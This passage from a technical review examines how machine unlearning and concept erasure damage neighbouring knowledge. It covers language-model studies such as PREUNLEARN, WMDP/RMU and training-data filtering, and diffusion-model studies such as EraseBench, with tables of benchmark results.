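When the researchers applied UIPE to the model from their experiment, it forgot both the targets and the related facts better but became slightly less useful overall. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, UIPE helped most when the forget set was 1 percent of the data, where it brought one method close to the best possible forgetting score with little other loss. When the forget set was 10 percent, UIPE didn't improve forgetting for that method and improved it only slightly for three others. Wang and colleagues also report improvements on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, in the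 version they published in November 2025.

TOFU measures how closely the model resembles one that never learned about the authors. It doesn't test whether someone can infer a removed fact from the remaining ones, so the evidence that UIPE achieves anything like deep unlearning comes mainly from the 12 invented people.

As in editing, a fact can have a gradient similar to the target's without supporting the target. Suppose Orme's marriage has a similarity of 0.6 with the target and the name of the next town's mayor has 0.3. With α at 0.5, the change acting on the marriage grows from 0.6|v| to 0.9|v|, and the change acting on the mayor's name grows from 0.3|v| to 0.45|v|. Both grow by half, so the enlargement is no more selective than the original unlearning. A supporting fact with a dissimilar gradient would hardly change at all.

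The developer has to choose α by hand, and different methods need different values. With gradient ascent, forgetting improved at first as α increased and then got worse, which the researchers attribute to over-forgetting. UIPE might still reach supporting facts that a search like DUMIC's would miss, and a developer could unlearn a minimum cut and then enlarge the resulting change. But this would also enlarge, by the same factor, the change's effect on nearby facts that should stay.

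## How does damage to other knowledge depend on distance from the target?

Any removal also damages some knowledge that should stay. When a developer removes a model's knowledge of Ilse Corran, the damage might fall mostly on the county's other mayors, or it might spread thinly over everything the model knows. The developer needs to know which before choosing what to put in the retain set and what to test afterward.

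### A hundred removals

The most systematic measurement for language models comes from Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*. They grouped Wikipedia passages into 10 topics by the similarity of their text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They drew 10 forget sets of 50 passages from each topic and unlearned each set separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate a version of itself that gives the unwanted words lower scores. Both models could already predict the passages well, so they had probably learned them in their original training.

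The researchers measured damage by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. For a text of n tokens (words or parts of words),

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ))

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. The perplexity ratio is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means that the tokens now get, on a geometric average, half of their former probability.

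With gradient ascent on Llama, the average ratio was 5.20 for the forget set, 3.80 for other passages on the same topic and 2.42 for passages on the other nine topics. The averages fell in this order for both models and all three methods. For gradient ascent on Llama, Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages, and the unlearned models' accuracy fell in the same order:

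| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 3.6 points |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 2.9 points |

On other topics, perplexity more than doubled, but the models lost only about one correct answer in 20. Much of the rise in perplexity therefore probably comes from something other than lost facts, such as getting worse at predicting how encyclopedia articles are written. The removal was also modest, since the models still answered 52.1 percent of the questions about the forget set correctly. The loss per question on other topics was almost a third of the intended loss, and those topics contain far more than 50 passages, so the models probably lost more knowledge in total outside the forget set than inside it.

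The other two methods were much milder. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forget set by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65, compared with 12.85 for gradient ascent on Qwen. Part of the reason they did less damage is simply that they did less of everything. For a fairer comparison, Su and colleagues divide the damage to an evaluation set e by the effect on the forget set f:

ρ = log(PPLₑ after / PPLₑ before) / log(PPL_f after / PPL_f before)

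This damage ratio is 0 if the evaluation set is undamaged, 1 if it is damaged as much as the forget set, and above 1 if it is damaged more. For gradient ascent on Llama, the average figures give a ratio of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. The ratio is less reliable when a method causes very little forgetting, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Damage also depended on the topics involved. Removing some topics caused wider damage than removing others, and some topics were more easily damaged when others were removed. The paper reports that damage varied by a factor of 2.15 between forget sets, but it gives the same figure for the gap between the forget set and other topics, so one of the two may be a mistake.

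### Predicting damage before it happens

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage ratio without running the removal. They described each pair of forget set and evaluation set by 80 features. Some measure a property of one set, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary or how similar its passages are to one another. Others compare the two sets, for example by the distance between their centroids (the averages of their embeddings). The predictor uses no gradients and no results from the unlearned model.

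They trained three standard kinds of predictor on eight of nine topics and tested them on the ninth, repeating this until each topic had served as the test. Then they tested the predictors on a tenth topic they had set aside. The table gives R², the share of the variation in damage that the predictions explain. The second column of results is for the predictor that had done best on the nine topics, and the third is for whichever predictor did best on the tenth.

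| Model and method | Nine topics, best predictor | Tenth topic, same predictor | Tenth topic, best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The middle column is the most realistic because a developer has to choose a predictor before seeing the damage. It suggests that damage from UNDIAL is quite predictable on a new topic, but that the predictions explain only about half of the variation in damage from gradient ascent and NPO.

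The distance between centroids carried the strongest signal: the farther apart the two sets were, the less damage there was. Features that described only one set mattered less, although forget sets made up of very similar passages tended to do more harm. Distance was not the whole story, however. When the researchers gave the predictors for Llama only the centroid features, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage fell from 0.54 to 0.43 for gradient ascent and from 0.56 to 0.35 for NPO, and stayed at about 0.6 for UNDIAL. (The size of these correlations is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives at least 0.86 for UNDIAL on both models.)

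The predictor also needs data from earlier removals, and here it had 90 unlearned models for each combination of model and method. A company that handles thousands of deletion requests could produce that many, but a developer who only needs to remove knowledge of one mayor would do better to run the removal and measure the damage. The predictions are for sets of passages, so they could show that knowledge about local government is at risk but not that the model will forget who runs the next town.

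### Damage that retraining would not cause

Comparing a model before and after unlearning doesn't show how much of the loss was avoidable, since a model retrained without the forget set can also lack some of the lost knowledge, as with Wexmouth's ferry service. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, therefore compare unlearned models with retrained ones, and count a loss as damage only if retraining would have avoided it. They can do this because they work with small image classifiers, which take less than half an hour to retrain.

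Their main experiment uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They deleted half of the couches from the training data and tested several unlearning methods. Influence unlearning, one of these, estimates how the deleted examples affected the weights and reverses the effect. Local Teacher Distillation is their own method. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each model classified correctly:

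| Pictures | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Influence unlearning | Local Teacher Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All remaining training pictures | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| New pictures, all classes | 72.1 | 69.6 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| Remaining training pictures of couches | 99.7 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 97.4 |
| New pictures of couches | 49.6 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |
| Deleted pictures of couches | 47.4 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 53.4 |

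The retrained model still recognizes 47.4 percent of the deleted couches because it learned what couches look like from the other half. An unlearned model should therefore score about 47 percent on them, not zero.

After influence unlearning, the model misclassified a quarter of the couches it was supposed to keep. The method still looks almost perfect in the first two rows, and these errors hardly affect the overall average because couches make up only about 1 percent of the pictures. Gradient ascent did even worse. The model recognized 66.6 percent of the couches it should keep and 68.6 percent of those it should forget, so gradient ascent weakened recognition of couches in general without singling out the deleted ones.

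The damage also extended beyond couches. Dolgova and Stich ranked pictures by how similar their activations in the next-to-last layer were to the average for the deleted pictures. The more similar a picture was, the more the unlearned models differed from the retrained one on it. They saw the same pattern with handwritten digits, where deleting the nines most harmed the digits whose representations were closest to nine.

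They can explain this pattern mathematically for a simple linear model. Suppose gradient ascent removes one example with feature vector x_f. For a retained example with feature vector x_q, the expected squared error exceeds that of the retrained model by approximately

c · σ² · ⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the data, and c depends on the deleted example and the training but not on the retained example. The term in angle brackets is the dot product of the two vectors, which measures their overlap. If the vectors are at right angles, the extra error is close to zero. Doubling the overlap quadruples the extra error. A large language model is far from linear, but the reason for the effect seems general: a weight change made for one example also acts on every other example that shares part of its representation.

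They also analyze methods that give the deleted examples random labels while training normally on the retained ones, called the retain set. In a simple model, if this training covers all the retained examples, predictions for those examples match the retrained model's, but predictions for new examples that overlap with the deleted ones can still be wrong. For Corran, this suggests that a retain set might protect the facts it lists about other mayors while similar unlisted facts are still damaged.

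Dolgova and Stich blame the random labels, which teach the model something that no retrained model would have learned. Their method first trains a small model on the retained pictures closest to the deleted ones, then uses its predictions for the deleted pictures as the labels. The choice of neighbors matters a great deal. When they trained the small model on randomly chosen retained pictures instead, the final model recognized only 20.0 percent of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4 percent for the retrained model. The equivalent for Corran would be to take the labels from a model trained on facts about similar mayors but not about her.

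All of this evidence comes from image classification. In language models, Xu and colleagues found that retained examples changed more when their representations were closer to the forget set. But they compared answers with those of the original model, so retraining might have produced some of the same changes. The distances barely changed during training, so a developer can measure them once at the start. When Xu and colleagues sampled the nearest retained examples more often during training, their score for neighboring facts rose by about six points.

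### Knowledge holes

A test that covers everything evenly can easily miss damage concentrated near the target. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looked for "knowledge holes", which are valid questions that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer.

They searched in two ways. First, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For example, if a removed text said to mix two chemicals to make a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Second, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete answer.

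The table compares the results with MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. RMU, which disrupts a model's activations on unwanted text, removed knowledge of hazardous biology. The other two methods removed harmful answers on subjects such as drugs and weapons.

| Method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Keyword questions graded 1 | Searched questions graded 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
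| RMU | 58.5% | 57.4% | 45.7% | 98.7% |
| NPO with a retain set | 53.5% | 53.6% | 31.7% | 82.3% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 53.5% | 51.6% | 75.2% | 89.4% |

The last column is weak evidence of how common the holes are, because the researchers kept only questions that had produced gibberish during the search. The keyword questions are a better guide because they weren't selected for failure, though there were only 105 for RMU and 161 for the other methods. Still, MMLU doesn't reveal the damage to a model that loses about one point on it but gives worthless answers to nearly half of the harmless questions near its target.

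Distance probably explains only part of the gap. These questions require written answers, and a model can lose the ability to write them while still scoring well on a multiple-choice test like MMLU, as Gemma did in the DUMIC experiments. The RMU model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and other sciences.

Ko and colleagues' results are compatible with the decay that Su and colleagues measured. Ko and colleagues describe the searched questions as covering broader, unrelated topics, which would suggest that damage does not fade with distance. But for RMU, those questions were similar in meaning to the keyword questions, and the researchers suspect that the search stayed close to the removed subject.

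Repairing the damage afterward did not work well. The researchers took a model unlearned with LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, and trained it on the questions it had failed. Its average grade on the keyword questions rose from 3.5 to 7.5, but 10 percent of its answers to the removed prompts were harmful again. With a different training objective, 90 percent were. The researchers also added the failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again from the original model. This kept harmful answers at zero, but over three rounds the share of keyword questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5 percent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6, and each new search found more failures. Adding known failures to the retain set evidently doesn't prevent the next round of unlearning from damaging other knowledge.

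### Whose neighbor?

These experiments do not all mean the same thing by distance, and the choice affects who counts as Corran's neighbor:

| Measure | What it compares | Likely neighbors of Corran |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a knowledge graph | Recorded relations | Daniel Orme, Wexmouth, the ferry firm |
| Text embeddings | The meaning of texts about two subjects | Other local politicians, ferry scandals elsewhere |
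| Activations | The model's internal state as it processes two subjects | Mayors of unrelated towns, perhaps people with similar names |

Graph steps are easy to count, but the count depends on how someone built the graph. Dahal and colleagues define the neighborhood as everything within a chosen number of steps of the target's subject. Every mayor in the world is two steps from Corran if the graph has a single node for the office of mayor, but only her predecessors are if it has a separate node for "mayor of Wexmouth". The choice of database also matters. Wikidata mostly records facts about particular things, while ConceptNet, which Dahal and colleagues also use, records looser associations such as what an object is used for, so the two would give the same target different neighbors.

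Text embeddings can measure the distance between topics without recorded relations. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find Wikipedia articles related to a removed topic, and measures distance by either cosine similarity or an article's rank in the results. Rank can mislead because Wikipedia covers some subjects much more densely than others. The 400th result for influenza may still be about a related disease, while the 50th for the Hadza people of Tanzania may be unrelated. Words with several meanings can also make unrelated articles appear close. The nearest results for Agent Orange, the herbicide, include an album of the same name and the color orange. When paid online workers compared two topics, they agreed with the ranking 85 to 97 percent of the time if one topic was among the closest and the other was distant, but only about as often as chance if both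 were distant. A developer can therefore rely on this measure to separate near topics from distant ones, but not to order the distant ones.

Activations come closest to the mechanism that Dolgova and Stich describe, and they can link subjects that people would not think to connect. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, argue that models store more facts than they have separate directions for, so the representations of different facts overlap and an edit to one disturbs others. In the first layer of GPT-J, the representations of the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky overlap completely, as do those of Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would therefore also change Bukovsky's. The names in each pair end alike, so some of this overlap may come from spelling. Larger models had less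 overlap.

Other candidates include gradient similarity and similarity in the form of the answers, for which *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers preliminary evidence in models that handle both images and text.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the study of editing damage in which Wang and colleagues retrained the most disturbed facts. They measured the same edits to GPT-2 XL in two graphs, a knowledge graph and a similarity graph that links facts with similar embeddings. The table gives the average rise in perplexity for edits to closely connected facts:

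| Edits | Graph | One step away | Two steps away | Not connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, by fine-tuning | Knowledge | 5.8 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| One, by fine-tuning | Similarity | 11.0 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Fifty, with ROME | Knowledge | 99.1 | 83.8 | 64.8 |
| Fifty, with ROME | Similarity | 81.9 | 77.1 | 90.0 |

After the single edit, damage grew with distance in the knowledge graph and shrank with distance in the similarity graph, which supports the researchers' preference for similarity. After fifty edits with ROME, both trends reversed, and damage was greatest among facts that the similarity graph didn't connect to the target. Wang and colleagues conclude that distance in a knowledge graph has no consistent relation to damage. Their figures suggest that distance in a similarity graph doesn't either, at least once many edits have badly damaged a model.

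The measures differ most on facts that matter to someone choosing what to remove and what to protect. "Orme's wife is the mayor" is one step from Corran in a graph and helps a user identify her, whether or not its activations resemble those of the target. A mayor three counties away has no recorded link to Corran and reveals nothing about her, but knowledge of that mayor may be among the first to be damaged when Corran is removed. A developer who uses only the graph could find the fact about Orme's wife but never think to test knowledge of the other mayor. One who uses only activations could protect the facts closely linked to both mayors without noticing that some of those linked to Corran identify her.

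## What abilities are lost when a whole subject area is removed?

Removing a whole subject from a model may damage its knowledge of related subjects, just as removing Ilse Corran may damage its knowledge of other mayors. Removing knowledge relevant to biological weapons puts ordinary biology at risk, and removing medicine puts biology and chemistry at risk. Developers often know before training which subjects a model should lack, which gives them options that hardly exist for removing individual people. They can leave the subject out of the training data, or train the model so that most of the subject ends up in a part they can delete later.

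### Where a subject ends

Removing a subject area requires deciding which texts belong to it. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) used Wikipedia's category tree to collect articles on biology. Following the subcategories also brought in biographies of biologists, which the researchers kept to test unlearning on messy data.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used keywords to find text relevant to biological threats. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers, and after further checks the list had 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were about something else. A classifier can then check the flagged documents and restore some. In the data for the last phase of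 training, keywords alone removed 9.4 percent of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0 percent at a strict threshold and 2.0 percent at a looser one.

Filtering out whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still misses passages on the subject being removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from a collection of educational web pages. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. About 77 percent of all pages contained at least one medical token.

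Rathi and Radford also labeled individual tokens with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often recognize. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already labeled medical. The second rule is meant to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run, and applied it to the full collection.

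These tools still need a definition of medicine. Rathi and Radford based theirs mostly on what three medical tests cover. It includes human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health, childcare or non-medical biochemistry. Losing physiology therefore counts as success, although another developer might want to protect it as the subject closest to medicine.

### WMDP and RMU

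*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test and a standard method for removing hazardous subjects. The test, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on computer security and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so researchers can measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any.

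RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains a model on two kinds of text. It pushes the activations at a chosen layer toward a random direction when the text is hazardous, and keeps them close to their original values when the text is something the model should still handle well.

The texts to keep are often general Wikipedia articles, which give ordinary biology little specific protection. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) instead used texts on ordinary biology and computing, but a variant of RMU then removed almost nothing. The researchers point out that the texts to forget and the texts to keep came from the same source and overlapped in their wording.

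Without such protection, the losses close to the target can be large, as the knowledge holes that Ko and colleagues found after RMU show.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

To find out what abilities are lost through filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, after dropping 405 of the 1,273 because three other models had picked the right answers without being given the questions. In a second version of the test, the prompt leaves out the answer options, and the researchers check which option the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25 percent on either version.

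| Filter | Threat questions, options shown | Threat questions, options hidden | MMLU | LAMBADA | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Keywords throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with classifier added in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when the options were shown. Some of the margin they kept may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, so it is hard to say how much knowledge survived.

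The model in the last row has a higher average score for general ability, almost entirely because of its gain on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The researchers replaced the filtered documents with other text to keep the amount of training equal, so the scores reflect the added text as well as the removal.

The paper tested high school and college biology separately as the subject adjacent to the target. It left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the target. It charts the results without giving numbers, and its conclusion that filtering did no apparent net harm covers only abilities outside biology.

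### Isolating a subject during training

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let a model learn biology but tried to control where it was stored. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of each layer for biology. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7 percent of the tokens:

1. Biology articles update only the reserved part.
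2. For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved part is switched off, so the model learns to manage without it.
3. The remaining articles update the whole model in the usual way.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero.

They compared this with two filters. One removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

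The researchers express the lost abilities as compute penalties. They trained ordinary models of several sizes and fitted the curve ℓ = α · C^(−β), where C is the training compute and ℓ is the prediction loss (the logarithm of perplexity). The curve shows how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a given loss. If it would need only 62 percent of the full amount, the penalty is 38 percent.

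| Subjects | Filter out biology | Filter out biology and adjacent subjects | Isolate and delete biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative figures are improvements. Both filters kept the total amount of training the same, so the models were trained on more history and geography text in place of biology text.

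Filtering out only biology articles still reduced ability in adjacent subjects by 7 percent, because those articles also contain some medicine and chemistry. Under the retraining standard, this loss isn't collateral.

Isolation removed more biology than either filter, but it harmed the adjacent subjects far more than the narrow filter did. Shilov and colleagues count it as an advantage that isolation harmed those subjects less than the broad filter did. A developer who cares about medicine might still choose the narrow filter and accept that the model keeps slightly more biology.

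The large loss probably has to do with how isolation handles unlabeled text. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialize, unlabeled text on the target also tends to update it. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, a model saw 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After deletion of the reserved part, it knew only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens. This tendency helps when a classifier misses part of the target, but medical articles contain a lot of biology, and some medical knowledge may end up in the reserved part along with it.

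More recent work extends the idea to several subjects and to models that have already been trained. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trained 800-million-parameter models with a removable module for each subject. These closely matched filtered models without requiring the developer to train a separate model for every combination of subjects. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts with models divided into "experts", sub-networks that handle different inputs. It trains chosen experts to take over hazardous knowledge so that a developer can remove those experts.

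### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They either hid the medical tokens behind a placeholder or left them visible without training the model to predict them. For the largest model, hiding the tokens caused a 7,000-fold slowdown, so an unfiltered model would need only 1/7,000 of the computation to reach the same loss on medical text. Filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold.

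A 30-fold slowdown equals a compute penalty of about 97 percent, close to the 95 and 96 percent that Shilov and colleagues measured for their document filters. But the 7,000-fold slowdown may overstate how much medicine the model lost. A model that has never had to produce medical words gives them very low probabilities, which raises the loss regardless of what else it has learned. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this effect before calculating their penalties. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

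Token filtering slightly reduced multiple-choice scores in biology, which is adjacent to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. The researchers varied how much text they filtered, from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens, using models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering always harmed biology less than document filtering did. More aggressive filters harmed every subject.

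The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text nearly as well as an unfiltered model. After further training, the models whose medical tokens had been hidden refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary ones. They were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make them refuse questions about only one branch of medicine.

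### Six models with the same data

If isolation makes a subject easier to delete, it might also help ordinary unlearning methods. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) with six 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. They used selective gradient masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps and did not delete the reserved part afterward. More masking put biology farther from the other subjects on three statistical measures of final-layer activations, with the largest change between 40 and 60 percent.

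They then unlearned biology from each model with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) is a form of gradient ascent that concentrates on the words a model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on the retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third method was RMU. The researchers compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that perplexity had risen by about half. The table shows how much less damage the most separated models suffered than the model trained without masking:

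| Method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, within the margin of error | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The adjacent subjects were again medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. None of the methods trained on them, and they were damaged more than the other subjects. WGA gives the clearest evidence that separation protects them. RMU did about a hundred times less damage to the retained subjects than WDR, so even a fourfold reduction in RMU's damage is small in absolute terms.

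Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, whereas Wybitul and colleagues varied only the model. But as well as changing how separate the subjects are, masking concentrates biology in a few parameters and slows the learning of biology. Shilov and colleagues measured a compute penalty of 85 percent on biology even before they deleted the reserved part. The most separated models therefore probably had less biology to remove, which may explain some of their advantage.

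### Would a general benchmark show the loss?

MMLU accuracy is still the usual measure of what a model keeps after researchers remove WMDP's subjects. Both *Distinguishable Deletion* and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) use it. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues count four of them as close to their target. Their keyword filter lowered the overall score by 1.7 points. If all subjects counted equally, that could mean a loss of 1.7 points in every subject, or a loss of 24 points in those four and none elsewhere. The overall score would be the same in both cases, which is a good reason to report biology separately, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

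A model's general knowledge score can rise while its performance on subjects close to the removed one falls. When Shilov and colleagues filtered out biology and its neighboring subjects, the compute penalty on the neighboring subjects was 67 percent, but general knowledge improved. A developer who tested only history and geography would have concluded that the filter had improved the model.

Testing each adjacent subject separately would reveal these losses if the tests also required written answers. Multiple-choice scores can hide the kind of damage done to Gemma in the DUMIC experiments.

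### Before or after training

Removing a subject before training makes the removal last longer. Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on biology until the models predicted it as well as an ordinary model. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 85 million after the narrow filter, and 92 million after the broad filter or isolation. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap with their largest models, which needed 13 times as much medical text after token filtering as after RMU.

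The evidence that early removal does less damage to neighboring subjects is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Both had similarly small effects on general ability. Circuit breaking removed more hazardous knowledge when the test showed the answer options, and filtering removed more when it didn't, so the comparison doesn't show how much each would reduce general ability at the same level of forgetting. Where developers draw the boundary may matter more than when they remove the subject. Both of Shilov and colleagues' filters worked before training and removed nearly the same amount of biology, yet one harmed the model's knowledge of adjacent subjects almost ten times as much as the other.

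Filtering and circuit breaking can also remove different abilities. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about biological threats quite well, even though they lacked the facts themselves. Circuit breaking also impaired models' ability to use the passage. That is an advantage if an attacker supplies the passage, but it could be a serious loss for a biologist who wants help with a paper on ordinary virology.

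## Can a concept be removed cleanly when it overlaps with others?

The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues suggests that removal does more damage when a model represents the target and other knowledge similarly. Such damage is easy to see in text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. Most research on erasing concepts from these models uses diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture appears. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and the model's cross-attention layers use these vectors to steer each step.

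Suppose a developer wants such a model to stop drawing horses. If the developer removes too little, a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack still produces a horse. If the developer removes too much, a prompt for a donkey no longer produces a donkey. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured both errors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model from 2022. Their indirect prompts mention things that often appear with horses, such as saddles and polo, but never horses themselves:

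| Model | Direct prompts that produce a horse | Indirect prompts that produce a horse | Accuracy kept on related animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 75.5% | 100% |
| After ESD | 20% | 33.5% | 81.1% |
| After STEREO | 0% | 7.5% | 14.7% |

ESD trains the model to steer away from the named concept. STEREO also searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model against them. When used to remove horses, STEREO nearly stopped them from returning, but the model lost most of its ability to draw related animals. Wang and colleagues argue that no method could completely avoid this trade-off, because the concepts overlap inside the model.

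### What disappears along with the target

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench to find out which other concepts suffer. It has more than 100 concepts and covers four kinds of relation. A classifier checks whether each picture shows what the prompt asked for. The table gives its accuracy on related concepts that should have stayed, for the original model and after three of the five methods tested:

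| Relation | Example (erased, kept) | Original | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance | Cat, tiger | 85.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| Similar artistic style | Van Gogh, Cézanne | 69.0% | 22.8% | 49.2% | 27.4% |
| Same wider category | Goldfish, guppy | 92.1% | 36.7% | 66.9% | 60.1% |
| Familiar pair | Sun, moon | 88.5% | 57.5% | 70.7% | 64.6% |

Artists were the hardest to separate. After Receler, the model kept only a third of its accuracy on artists whose style resembled the erased artist's. UCE, which changes the cross-attention weights with a single calculation instead of training, preserved much more. After UCE, the model was 82.7 percent accurate on similar-looking things, but it still drew the erased concept for 41.8 percent of prompts.

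The results for cats include both kinds of error. Receler reduced the success rate of prompts for a cat to 5 percent, but it also reduced the rate for a tiger from 100 percent to 27 percent. AdvUnlearn, which trains against prompts designed to bring the target back, left the rate for a tiger at 99 percent and reduced the rate for a cat to 19 percent, but prompts for a kitten still worked 87 percent of the time. Neither method affected prompts for houses or hot air balloons.

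Accuracy also doesn't reflect some of the damage, since a tiger can be recognizable and still have misplaced legs. Amara and colleagues asked 11 people to compare pictures of related concepts from before and after erasure with UCE, and the participants mostly preferred the pictures from before.

When the researchers removed cats and put tigers and panthers in the retain set, pictures of related animals improved, but cats gradually came back as more animals were added to the set. The researchers show this only with sample pictures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Naming a broader replacement concept, such as Post-Impressionism for Van Gogh, didn't reliably help either.

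*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) used 5,056 prompts that combine everyday objects with sizes, colors and materials, such as a small red metallic chair. Erasing "cup" with any of four methods cut the success rate for cups from about 92 percent to 8–10 percent, and the rate for wine glasses from 91 percent to 41–48 percent.

The resemblance between wine glasses and cups may explain less than half of the accuracy lost on wine glasses. Across all the concepts that should have stayed, including giraffes and traffic lights, average accuracy fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 67 percent for the same four methods. Wine glasses did 12 to 19 points worse than that average. The broader drop conflicts with Amara and colleagues' finding that erasure left unrelated things alone. Unusual combinations, such as a small red wooden elephant, may be easier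 to disrupt than a plain house, even though the original model could draw them.

Erasing a broad category had the opposite problem. After any of six methods erased "vehicle", more than 91 percent of prompts for particular vehicles, such as a car or a red car, still produced one, compared with 95.7 percent before. Erasing the names of all the variants one after another worked better than erasing them together.

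Saha and colleagues also found a side effect that has little to do with similarity. They asked for pictures of two objects and gave only one an attribute, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant." The original model put the attribute on the wrong object in 35 percent of pictures. This rose to between 52 and 61 percent when they erased the object that should have had the attribute. Erasing the couch, for example, might turn the plant blue.

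### A lower limit on the damage

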